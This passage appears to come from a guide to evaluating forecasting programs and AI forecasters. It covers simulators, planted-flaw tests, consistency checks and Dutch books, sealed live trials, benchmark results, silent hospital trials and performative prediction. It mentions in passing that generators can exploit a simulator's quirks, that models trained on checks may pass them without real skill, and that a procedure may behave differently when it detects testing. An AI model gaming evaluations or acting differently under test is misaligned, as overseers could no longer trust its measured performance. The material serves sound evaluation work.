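A simulator contains only what its authors put in. If the simulated people never stay at home when an outbreak gets bad, the test can't show how a program handles that change in behavior. A program that makes the same mistaken assumptions as the simulator will also score better than it should. A generator that receives scores from a simulator can learn that simulator's quirks, so the final test should use a different simulator, preferably written by other people.

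The tester can check a simulator against real data where they exist. If a simple classifier can tell simulated winters from real ones, the simulator fails to reproduce some feature of real winters. The tester can also compare the programs' ranking on ordinary simulated winters with their ranking in the backtest. Lee and colleagues made a similar comparison for 30 language models. The rank correlation between the models' scores on the game and on real-world questions was 0.43, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. The researchers also warn that the game's computer-controlled players follow fixed rules, so skill at forecasting them may not carry over to opponents who adapt.

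For these reasons, invented data are better for finding weaknesses than for estimating accuracy. When reports go missing, the error in chance_of_rise comes from its formula, so it would occur in any real winter with the same reporting failure. If another program handles the simulated failure well, the tester still doesn't know what Brier score that program will get next winter.

### Planting flaws to test the tests

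To find out how often the tests miss problems, the tester can plant faulty programs among the real candidates. The tester copies ordinary flu programs and puts one flaw into each, such as a formula with the wrong sign, a table of last winter's outcomes or a command that changes the forecast after a certain date. Reviewers should not know which programs are faulty or how many are faulty. Software engineers use a similar method, called mutation testing, to find out whether their automatic tests would detect a mistake.

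If the tests catch 36 of 40 planted programs, the detection rate is 90%. Because 40 is a small sample, the 95% interval runs from about 76% to 97%. If 50 of the 500 real candidates have flaws of the same kinds, the tests would miss five of them at a detection rate of 90% and 12 at 76%.

A test can have a high overall detection rate and still often miss one kind of flaw. Suppose the 40 programs contain ten examples of each of four flaws, and the four programs the test misses all change their forecasts after a certain date. The detection rate for that flaw is only 60%, with an interval from about 26% to 88%. The tester also has to count false alarms on programs that experts have checked line by line, because a test that rejected every program would catch all 40 flawed ones.

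The 90% applies only to flaws like the planted ones. People tend to plant flaws they can easily think of and describe, and their tests probably check for the same ones. It helps to have someone else design some of the flaws and to add copies of any real flaws that earlier tests missed.

### Answers that cannot all be right

Suppose a procedure gives a 0.7 chance that flu admissions will rise next week in Ohio and a 0.6 chance that they will rise in Texas. The chance that they rise in both states can't be more than 0.6, because whenever both rise, Texas rises. It also can't be less than 0.3, because the two probabilities add up to 1.3 and the excess over 1 has to be overlap. If the procedure puts the chance of a rise in both states at 0.25, at least one of its three answers is wrong whatever happens next week, although the check can't identify which one.

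Other checks work in the same way:

| Check | Rule | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.6 for a rise and 0.5 for no rise |
| Paraphrase | The same question in other words gets the same answer | 0.6 for "will rise" and 0.7 for "will be higher than this week" |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is at most P(B) | 0.3 for over 10,000 admissions and 0.2 for over 8,000 |
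| Conjunction | P(A and B) is at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 and at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B) | 0.7 for Ohio, 0.6 for Texas and 0.25 for both |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.5 for Ohio, 0.8 for Texas if Ohio rises, and 0.3 for both |
| Time order | An event is at least as likely by a later date | 0.4 for a peak by January 1 and 0.35 for a peak by February 1 |

Forecasts of one event made on successive dates should also be consistent, which means that changes between them shouldn't be predictable. If next Monday's probability is predictably higher than today's, today's is too low. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests this by checking whether a language model's initial belief predicts how the belief will change. If high probabilities tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, the model is reinforcing its first answer instead of following the evidence.

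### Measuring a contradiction as a betting profit

In 1937, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti published a proof that a set of probabilities is consistent exactly when nobody can make a guaranteed profit by betting against it. Each probability serves as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. If the prices are 0.7 for Ohio, 0.6 for Texas and 0.25 for both, a bettor can sell one ticket on Ohio and one on Texas for 1.30 and buy one ticket on both for 0.25, which leaves 1.05. The bettor's net payout on the three tickets is at most 1, whatever happens, so the profit is at least 0.05.

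- If admissions rise in both states, the bettor pays out 2 and collects 1, for a profit of 0.05.
- If they rise in only one state, the bettor pays out 1, again for a profit of 0.05.
- If they rise in neither, the bettor keeps the whole 1.05.

Such a set of bets is a Dutch book. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes the size of the best one as a measure of inconsistency in AI systems. If pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, and eᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the bettor chooses stakes bᵢ to make the worst-case value of

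Σ bᵢ(eᵢ − pᵢ)

as large as possible. The sizes of the stakes can add up to at most 1, and a negative stake is a bet against the event. In the example, the bettor divides the stake equally among three tickets, so the guaranteed profit is 0.05/3, or about 0.017. A standard optimisation method finds the best stakes, even for many events.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026) explain in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that this profit also equals the size of the smallest adjustment that makes the answers consistent, where size means the largest change to any single answer. Here, changing each of the three answers by 0.017, to 0.683, 0.583 and 0.267, is just enough.

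### How often language models contradict themselves

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed these checks for AI systems whose answers people can't verify. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 380 forecasting questions, with 1,220 variants in all. The negation check used 175 pairs of questions, and the paraphrase check used 104 questions with three rewordings each. The time-order check used 50 questions, such as what the men's 100-metre record would be, each asked for five different years. Another 51 sets of questions tested whether the models' answers followed Bayes' rule, P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A).

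Fluri and colleagues scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted scores above 0.2 as strong:

| Check | Strong violations, GPT-3.5 | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Time order | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the score for Bayes' rule is the square root of the gap between the two sides of the equation. A gap of 0.04 therefore counted as a strong violation of Bayes' rule, compared with 0.2 for negation. Even so, GPT-4 improved far less on Bayes' rule than on the simpler checks.

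A system can perform well and still give contradictory results. The same study tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays better than any human, on 200,000 positions in which rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game. In 0.6% of them, rotating or mirroring the board changed the engine's evaluation by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1.

More recent models pass many simple checks. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven models on invented cases in which they had to work out something hidden, such as whether a news source was careful. In separate conversations, each model estimated the chance that a claim was true, the chance that the source was careful, and the chance that the claim was true if the source was careful and if it was not. The other estimates together imply a value for the first. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct estimate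 differed from the implied one by less than two percentage points on average. Almost all the models' answers passed basic checks, such as whether probabilities added up to 1, but several models contradicted themselves when they had to reason about something hidden.

Potash also asked some questions in three different wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average inconsistency, but GLM's came mostly from changes of wording. Averaging several answers would therefore reduce GLM's inconsistency but leave most of Gemini's.

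How a tester asks the questions can matter as much as the choice of model. Andrews and Sarkar asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to predict 14 related events about a stock's next-day return, each in a separate conversation. When they asked about all 14 at once, the guaranteed profit fell almost to zero. Irrelevant remarks, such as one that the user's phone battery was at 70%, increased it. If real users will ask questions separately, the tester should too.

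### How well consistency tracks accuracy

Consistency would be much more useful if it predicted accuracy, especially for questions that won't have an answer for years. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, using ten checks and forecasters built on eight language models. They used 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 questions based on news articles, all about events after the models' training data ended.

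They measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting on it in a market whose prices follow the logarithmic score. This measure gives more weight to contradictions near 0 and 1. For example, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 for a question and its opposite score 0.01, while 0.89 and 0.01 score 0.057, although both pairs miss a total of 1 by 0.1. They counted a score of at least 0.01 as a failure. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the better reasoning models, failed 58% of the negation checks on the website questions.

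| | Correlation with Brier score, website questions | Correlation with Brier score, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional check | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conjunction check | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation check | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 0.55 | 0.38 |

A positive correlation means that forecasters with more violations also had worse Brier scores. The 0.92 was the highest of ten results from a small group of forecasters, so luck probably contributed, but the conditional check also did well on the news questions. Overall consistency predicted accuracy only slightly better than a general knowledge test did. An alternative measure of violations, based on statistical tests, gave higher correlations for all ten checks, at 0.85 and 0.66. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship arises partly because better models are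 both more consistent and more accurate.

Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger relationship across 15 newer models, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between guaranteed profit and Brier score. Some of those models may have seen the stock returns in training, which could have improved their accuracy. A model can be far more consistent than another but only slightly more accurate, since the guaranteed profit varied by a factor of about 100 between models while the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

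Once a tester has chosen a model, knowing which of its forecasts to distrust is more useful. Potash could measure each forecast's error because the invented cases had known probabilities. Within each of the seven models, larger contradictions went with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since two answers that disagree can't both be right. But checking for contradictions is still an easy way to find forecasts that need a second look.

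### Consistent and wrong

A procedure can pass every consistency check and still be badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, and whose answers are all consistent with one another. In Potash's test, even when a model's direct and implied answers nearly matched, the direct answer was typically wrong by the equivalent of 5 to 10 percentage points for a probability near 50%.

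Some programs are almost automatically consistent. Suppose a flu program simulates 10,000 possible winters and answers every question by counting the winters in which the event happens. If it uses the same 10,000 winters each time, its answers will be consistent, even if it simulates the wrong disease. Failing a consistency check would reveal a bug in such a program, but passing doesn't show whether its winters resemble real ones. Consistency checks are more informative for language models, which answer each question separately.

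A procedure that always returns 0.5 passes seven of the ten consistency checks that Paleka and colleagues used, including negation, paraphrase and conjunction. It fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. This may partly explain why conditional checks tracked accuracy better than most others.

### Training on the checks

Consistency checks can be scored without knowing outcomes, so a developer can generate an unlimited number of them and train a model to pass. The model may then learn to pass the checks without forecasting any better.

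Early experiments show that a method can improve consistency on one check without improving it on others. When Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to consider the opposite question before answering, strong violations of the negation check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those of the paraphrase check rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks a model related questions and adjusts the answers until they are consistent. It improved on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other checks or in accuracy.

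The mathematics helps explain the disappointing result. Changing 0.7, 0.6 and 0.25 to 0.683, 0.583 and 0.267 improves the average Brier score over the three questions, whichever states have a rise. But the guaranteed improvement is only about 0.0003, and the score on any one question can still get worse.

Training for accuracy can improve consistency as a side effect. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) compares a small language model before and after reinforcement learning on forecasting questions. Consistency violations, measured by guaranteed profit, fell by 15% overall and by 75% for conjunctions, but rose for negation.

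Other researchers train models directly for consistency. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) penalises a model when its short-range and long-range predictions disagree, and proves that, under certain assumptions, a small enough penalty keeps the model's beliefs from drifting predictably. LawZero, an AI safety organisation, combines a consistency penalty with learning from data in its proposed Scientist AI, a system meant to make predictions without pursuing goals of its own. The data are needed because inaccurate beliefs can also be consistent, and a consistency penalty alone wouldn't correct them.

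If a developer has trained a model on certain checks, the fact that it passes them is weak evidence of anything else. The tester should therefore keep some types of check out of the training, much like a holdout set. Paleka and colleagues also suggest having a second AI system search for questions on which the model is likely to contradict itself. If the model contradicts itself less often as training proceeds but its Brier score on real questions stays the same, it has probably learned only to make its answers agree.

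## Forecasting live events without acting on the forecasts

When a program forecasts next week's flu admissions, the outcome can't leak because it isn't yet in any table, web page or language model's memory. Most of the precautions that a backtest needs are therefore unnecessary. The program also has to handle whatever the real data contain on the day it runs, including problems that a simulator's designer didn't think of.

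Live forecasts can influence people, so the tester should seal them. A sealed forecast is a prediction of a future event, recorded so that nobody can change it and kept from anyone who could act on it until the tester grades it.

### A sealed winter of flu forecasts

Suppose that the earlier tests have left one favourite among the 500 flu programs. The tester could give it a sealed trial next winter as follows:

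1. Freeze the program. If it relies on a language model, freeze the model's version and instructions too.
2. Write down the questions, the data release that will settle each one, the scoring rule, the forecasts to compare against and the last Monday of the trial. Include a rule for weeks when the release doesn't appear.
3. Every Monday, copy the new data into the sandbox, run the program and store its forecast.
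4. Publish a fingerprint of the forecast the same day.
5. Keep the forecast from anyone who plans hospital beds, buys drugs or advises the public.
6. After the final data release, open all the forecasts, check them against the fingerprints and grade them together.

The fingerprint in step 4 is the output of a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code, such as the 64 characters produced by the common function SHA-256. Changing a single digit in the file changes the code completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code. The tester can therefore publish the code in November and the file in June, and anyone can check that they match.

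A fingerprint of the number 0.62 alone would not keep it secret. The program has only 101 possible outputs, so a reader could calculate the fingerprint of each and see which one matches. To prevent this, the tester adds a long random string to the file before calculating the fingerprint, and reveals it when revealing the forecast.

A fingerprint also can't show how many other forecasts the tester recorded. There are 512 possible sequences of weekly rises and falls over nine weeks. Someone who fingerprints a file for each sequence can later reveal only the one that was right every time. An outside party should therefore receive, date and count the fingerprints.

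The tester needs to set the last Monday in advance because scores drift up and down by luck. If the tester compares two equally good programs at 20 evenly spaced points and stops as soon as the difference passes a significance test with a 5% error rate, the chance of wrongly declaring a difference is about 25%.

The tester should compare the favoured program with a simple baseline, such as the share of past years in which admissions rose that week. The tester should also compare it with whatever the hospital uses now, because a program can easily beat the baseline and still be worse than the current method. If a manager plans beds from the CDC's combined forecast and a hunch, for example, the tester should record the manager's own probability every Monday.

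### ForecastBench and the market price

Several public competitions test AI systems, mostly language models that read the news, on live events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives the July 2026 standings of a benchmark that compares these systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests.

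ForecastBench has two kinds of questions. Software generates dataset questions from regularly updated figures, such as share prices and economic statistics. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and often concern one-off events that require more judgment. Developers can enter any system, including one that combines several models with search tools. A preliminary leaderboard shows a system's results on dataset questions once 225 of them have answers, which typically takes about ten days. The system joins the main leaderboard 50 days after submission.

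In July, the leading AI system was built by the company Cassi AI. It writes sub-questions, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them. A test comparing its accuracy with the superforecasters' gave a p-value of 0.41, so luck could easily explain the gap. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system also ranked above the median superforecaster forecast on market questions, and 17 entries did so on the preliminary leaderboard.

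The superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024, so they and the newest AI systems have not answered the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute compares them by statistical extrapolation, which it acknowledges becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that a human group that no longer answers new questions is not a current competitor. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

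Another of the company's objections was outdated within months. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) pointed out that superforecasters still led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By July, Cassi's system had overtaken the superforecasters.

Forecasters in a live test can't know the outcome, but they can still copy other people's forecasts. ForecastBench shows entrants the current market price for market questions. In a pseudonymous forum post, *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked whether any of 527 forecasters had beaten that price. Among those with enough settled questions to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none beat it after a correction for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. An entrant that repeated the price would therefore have looked about as good as the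 best, so matching the price's accuracy on these questions is weak evidence that a system can forecast where no market exists.

### Bots against professionals

Metaculus runs a benchmark called FutureEval, with tournaments in which AI systems and selected professional forecasters ("Pros") answer the same questions at about the same time. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyses the spring 2026 tournament, which ran from January to April. The tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten Pros answered 99 of the questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots to prevent copying.

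The main comparison is between the combined forecasts of the ten Pros and those of ten leading bots. Metaculus chose the bots by their scores on questions that the Pros did not answer. The 99 questions that both groups answered therefore served as a holdout, so luck in the selection could not inflate the bots' score on them.

For a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is

100 × ln(b/h),

where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what actually happened. If the humans gave it 0.80 and the bots 0.79, the bots score about −1.3. If the bots gave it only 0.65, they score about −21.

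Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the bot team's average score for each season:

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The Pros' lead was statistically significant in three of the first four seasons but in neither 2026 season. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems would surpass the Pros by mid-2027. By the summer, the teams were already too close to tell which was better.

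Telling them apart would take a long time. The 95% interval for the spring score ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which implies that scores on single questions had a standard deviation of about 18. By the sample-size formula given earlier, reliably detecting a true gap of 1.25 points would take about 1,650 questions, or 17 seasons the size of the spring one.

Individual Pros still did better than individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten Pros outscored every bot, and in summer four did. Combining the bots' forecasts helped only when the bots were good. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

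### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest open to anyone, including bots, though bots can't win prizes. According to Metaculus, each four-month season adds an average of about four questions a week, or roughly 70 in all.

Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that on September 5, 2026, an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang of Texas, said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reported that AI models took the top two places. Both are press accounts, and Metaculus's final leaderboard is the authoritative source for the exact order.

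Winning the Cup doesn't show that a bot forecasts better than the best humans. The scoring rewards entrants who are closest to the right answer for longest, so it favours those who answer everything and update often, which is easy for software. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a Metaculus analysis, shows how much participation matters. In the spring 2026 Cup, one of the site's own bots ranked 33rd against 1,130 humans, within the top 3%. It also ranked 33rd against the 54 humans who had forecast more than 75% of the questions, which is below the middle. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, likens such results to exhibition matches.

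### Who sees the forecasts

None of these competitions is a sealed test. Metaculus shows the crowd's current estimates on many open questions, though it hides some until a set date. Hiding the Pros' forecasts from the bots protects the comparison between them, but developers can still see what their own bots predict. Developers who enter ForecastBench can also see their own forecasts, and the institute's account of the benchmark describes nothing that would stop them from using those forecasts before the outcomes are known.

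Some forecasts reach the public directly. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents predictions from three companies, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, alongside those of experts and the Metaculus community. It includes the systems' reasons as well as their probabilities, even for events that haven't happened yet. This is a useful live comparison of AI systems with experts, but the forecasts aren't sealed. The CDC also publishes its combined flu forecast during the season, so Google's live flu entry was tested openly too.

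Other developers use their forecasts to make money. FutureSearch bets on the prediction market Kalshi when its system's forecast differs from the market price, and the Hindustan Times reported that the company's $100,000 portfolio had grown by 6% since June. A co-founder of Mantic told The Straits Times that customers already use its forecasts in trading decisions. A trading profit is hard to fake, but bets can lose money, and large ones move the price that other people rely on.

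Publishing forecasts does little harm to the grading when they can't affect the event. For example, a forecast of last month's rainfall statistics won't change how much it rained. But a widely read forecast of a bank failure might help cause the failure, and then a test that publishes forecasts can't measure how accurate the forecast would have been if nobody had seen it.

### Silent trials in hospitals

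Hospitals can get closer to a sealed test by running a silent trial. A model receives data on real patients as it comes in, and software stores the model's predictions but hides them from the clinicians treating those patients, who carry on as usual. Researchers later compare the predictions with what happened to the patients.

*The silent trial* (2022) describes a silent trial of a model that uses ultrasound images to predict whether an obstruction is causing an infant's hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney. Its developers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with an obstruction gets a higher score than one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

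The model had an AUC of 0.90 during development. In the silent trial, when no one was relying on its predictions, the AUC fell to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The researchers found that the new patients differed in age and in which kidney was obstructed, and that the image format had changed. After they corrected for these problems, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial data.

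A silent trial still needs a reliable record of the right answers. The kidney study counted an infant as having an obstruction if the infant had surgery. As the researchers acknowledge, the decision to operate also depends on the family's preferences, the surgeon's judgment and guidelines that change over time. A model could therefore score well by predicting surgeons' decisions, including the mistaken ones. The study also treated repeated scans of the same kidney as independent, which makes the sample look larger than it is.

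Hundreds of American hospitals adopted Epic's model for warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before outsiders had tested it thoroughly. Epic, a large supplier of medical records software, had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test on more than 38,000 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert level they studied, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis. Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it, but a silent trial in each hospital would have shown whether tuning was enough.

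Researchers don't yet agree on how to run or report silent trials. A scoping review of silent trials for medical AI found that most papers reported AUC and similar measures. Far fewer checked the recorded outcomes against what clinicians found at the bedside, or studied how staff would use the model. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), a broader review of medical AI after development, also describes inconsistent terms and very different study designs.

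Keeping predictions hidden is difficult in a busy hospital. A nurse who glimpses a high sepsis score may call a doctor early, and prompt antibiotics may then prevent the sepsis. The trial would record a false alarm even though the warning was right. The team should store the scores outside the medical record, log everyone who opens them and separately analyse any patient whose clinicians saw a score.

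Hiding the output also raises an ethical problem if the model flags a patient as being in danger. Until the trial ends, nobody knows whether its warnings are reliable, and acting on a false one can do harm too. The hospital should decide beforehand who may look at the results early and what would justify revealing them to staff. An independent committee can review the results without telling ward staff about individual scores.

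### Running two weather models side by side

Weather services routinely run a new model beside the one in use. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which supplies forecasts to national weather services, runs an upgraded version of its model in parallel with the operational one for months before switching. Both versions forecast the same days, so forecasters can compare the two sets of errors directly. The parallel run also shows whether the new version finishes on time and whether the software that uses its output still works.

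The centre took a similar approach with its AI model, AIFS. It began publishing experimental forecasts in 2023 and made the model operational in February 2025, while continuing to run its physics-based model.

Forecasters and outside users can usually see the new output during these parallel runs. This hardly affects the grading, because reading a forecast doesn't change a storm's course. But someone might act on the unproven forecast, so weather services label the output as experimental and keep issuing official warnings from the established system.

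Weather forecasts can also be checked unusually quickly. Thousands of stations around the world record the outcome of a five-day forecast five days later. But a parallel run lasting a few months may include no major hurricane near a populated coast, so it can miss the kind of weakness that appeared when researchers withheld the strongest storms from a model's training data.

### Waiting for the answers

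Most forecasters have to wait longer than that. There are only about 25 flu questions per winter, so one winter of sealed forecasts can show that a program fails badly on live data, but it can't confirm a small improvement.

It therefore helps to use live weeks only for questions the faster tests can't settle. The tester can discard most of the 500 programs using backtests and invented data, then use the winter to check whether the favourite program's advantage lasts.

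Procedures built on language models may be out of date before their test results arrive. In the spring Metaculus tournament, forecasting ended in mid-April, and Metaculus allowed until May 31 for late answers. Wilson published the analysis on September 2, almost ten months after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, the model used by the best of the site's own bots. If a company withdraws a model during a trial, the tester has to end the trial early or start again with a different procedure.

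Grading only the questions that already have answers can be badly misleading. Suppose a tester asks in January whether each of 100 events will happen before the end of the year, and each has a 30% chance. By the end of June, about 15 have happened. The others could still happen, so every settled question has the answer "yes". On those questions, a program that gave each event the correct probability of 0.3 has a Brier score of 0.49, while one that gave 0.9 has a score of 0.01. At the end of the year, their expected scores over all 100 questions are 0.21 and 0.57. The tester should therefore group questions by their final deadline and grade each group only after that deadline has passed.

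### From weeks to years

A good record on short-range questions shows that a procedure can find relevant facts, use past frequencies and avoid overconfidence. These skills also help with long-range forecasts. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. So people who forecast well at one range tend to do better at others, at least within a year.

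Small forecasting errors can grow over longer periods. Suppose a war has a 1% chance of starting in any given month, and a procedure puts the chance at 2%. Over one month, the error worsens the procedure's expected Brier score by only 0.0001, and it would take about 3,100 independent one-month questions to distinguish the procedure from a forecaster who gives the correct 1%. But if the procedure applies the same monthly rate to the next five years, it puts the chance of war at 70%, when the true chance is 45%. That error would matter a great deal to anyone making plans, but it would be very hard to detect in a short tournament.

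A forecaster can do well over a few weeks by assuming that things will stay as they are, because they mostly do. The result over ten years may depend on technologies, laws or leaders that nobody is asking about yet. The Hindustan Times quotes Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, as saying that people still have an edge over periods of years. According to the article, competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for a rigorous test.

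Decision-makers also want to know what would happen in the long term if they adopted a policy, whereas most tournament questions are about what will happen. Even a perfect record on unconditional questions would not show that a system can answer conditional ones like these. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and were working on a better measure.

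A tester can learn something about longer horizons by measuring a program's skill at several shorter ones. The flu program could forecast one, four, 12 and 26 weeks ahead, and the tester could plot its skill at each. If its skill is already near zero at 12 weeks, the tester has no reason to trust its forecasts for next year. If it still has skill at 26 weeks, a forecast for 40 weeks ahead is more believable than before, but one for 2040 is still largely untested.

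For questions about the distant future, the tester can ask for predictions about the steps that would have to come first. If a procedure predicts that a new vaccine will halve flu admissions by 2040, it should also be able to predict when trials will begin, when regulators will approve the vaccine and how many people will take it in the first winter. If the trials start four years later than predicted, the tester has a reason to doubt the 2040 forecast long before anyone can grade it.

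## What tests without exposure cannot show

The tests described so far are safe because nobody acts on the predictions, but this also means they can't show what happens once people do. Publishing a forecast can change the outcome, real use can involve cases unlike any in the tests, and a procedure that can detect when it is being tested may behave differently in real use.

### Predictions that change their own outcomes

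A performative prediction changes the chance of what it predicts once it is known. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a loan applicant to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate. The higher payments make a default more likely. Traffic and share price forecasts can also change what they predict, because drivers and traders respond to them.

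Suppose that a program forecasts whether depositors will rush to withdraw their money from a certain bank this month. If nobody publishes a forecast, the chance of a run is 0.1. If someone publishes a probability p, the chance becomes

0.1 + 0.8p.

In a sealed test, a program that returns 0.1 gets the best expected score. But publishing a forecast of p raises the chance of a run to 0.1 + 0.8p. Publishing 0.1 raises the chance to 0.18, so the forecast is too low, and publishing 0.18 instead raises it to 0.244. The only forecast that is still correct after publication is 0.5, the solution to p = 0.1 + 0.8p. Sealed tests can measure the 0.1 in this formula but not the 0.8, because the forecasts are never published.

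Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the outcomes that its own use produces. Repeated retraining can reach such a model. In the bank example, this means publishing a forecast, seeing how often runs happen, correcting the forecast and repeating. Each correction closes a fifth of the remaining gap to the stable forecast, so ten corrections take the forecast from 0.1 to about 0.46. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges under certain conditions, including that the outcomes don't respond too strongly to changes in the model.

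A stable forecast can still be a terrible one. In the bank example, the expected Brier score of a published forecast is 0.1 + 0.6p(1 − p), which gives these results:

| Published forecast | Chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.154 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The stable forecast of 0.5 has the worst score. Forecasts of 0 and 1 tie for the best, although publishing 1 makes a run nine times as likely as publishing 0 does. A generator that learned from the scores of published forecasts could therefore produce programs that cause bank runs as easily as programs that prevent them. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes another example in which retraining converges to the worst possible model.

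Accuracy after publication is therefore weak evidence that a forecast does any good. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape events and still make predictions that no practical calculation could tell apart from the true outcomes. It then asks whether such a predictor is worth having.

Other forecasts make themselves less likely to come true. Suppose flu admissions in a region have a 0.8 chance of rising if no forecast is published. Publishing a forecast of p lowers that chance to 0.8 − 0.3p, because people who read a warning avoid crowds. A published forecast of 0.8 would therefore lower the chance to 0.56, and the program would look overconfident even though its warning had kept people out of hospital.

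The best argument for relying on sealed tests is that most forecasts barely affect what they predict. For example, a flu forecast that only a hospital's bed manager reads has little effect on how many people catch flu. For questions like this, a sealed score is a good guide to accuracy in use. The tester can usually identify the exceptions by asking who will see the forecast, what they could do about it and whether that would change the outcome.

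*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reviews several refinements of retraining, such as limiting how much a model can change from one round to the next. These methods require observing what happens after people start using a model, so they can't replace exposure.

### Accurate models that harm patients

A medical model can remain accurate in use because decisions based on it harm patients. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying patients because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only the patients with the longest predicted survival. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds treatment from the patients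 it would have helped.

Some invented numbers show why monitoring could miss the harm. Suppose that half the patients have fast-growing tumours and that radiotherapy makes no difference to survival for the others:

| | Everyone gets radiotherapy | The model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival, slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Six-month survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| The model's AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

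A team that monitored only the AUC would think the model had improved, even though one in five patients with fast-growing tumours would die within six months when radiotherapy would have kept them alive longer.

Checking calibration would reveal that something had changed, because the model predicted 40% survival for a group in which only 20% survived. But good calibration would not prove that the model was useful, because a useful model of this kind has to lose its calibration once a hospital starts using it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, the hospital either treats patients as it did before or has changed treatment only where treatment makes no difference.

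The AUC of a beneficial model can also fall. If doctors successfully treat the patients a model flags as high-risk, those patients no longer do much worse than the others. A hospital that withdrew the model because of its low AUC would harm patients.

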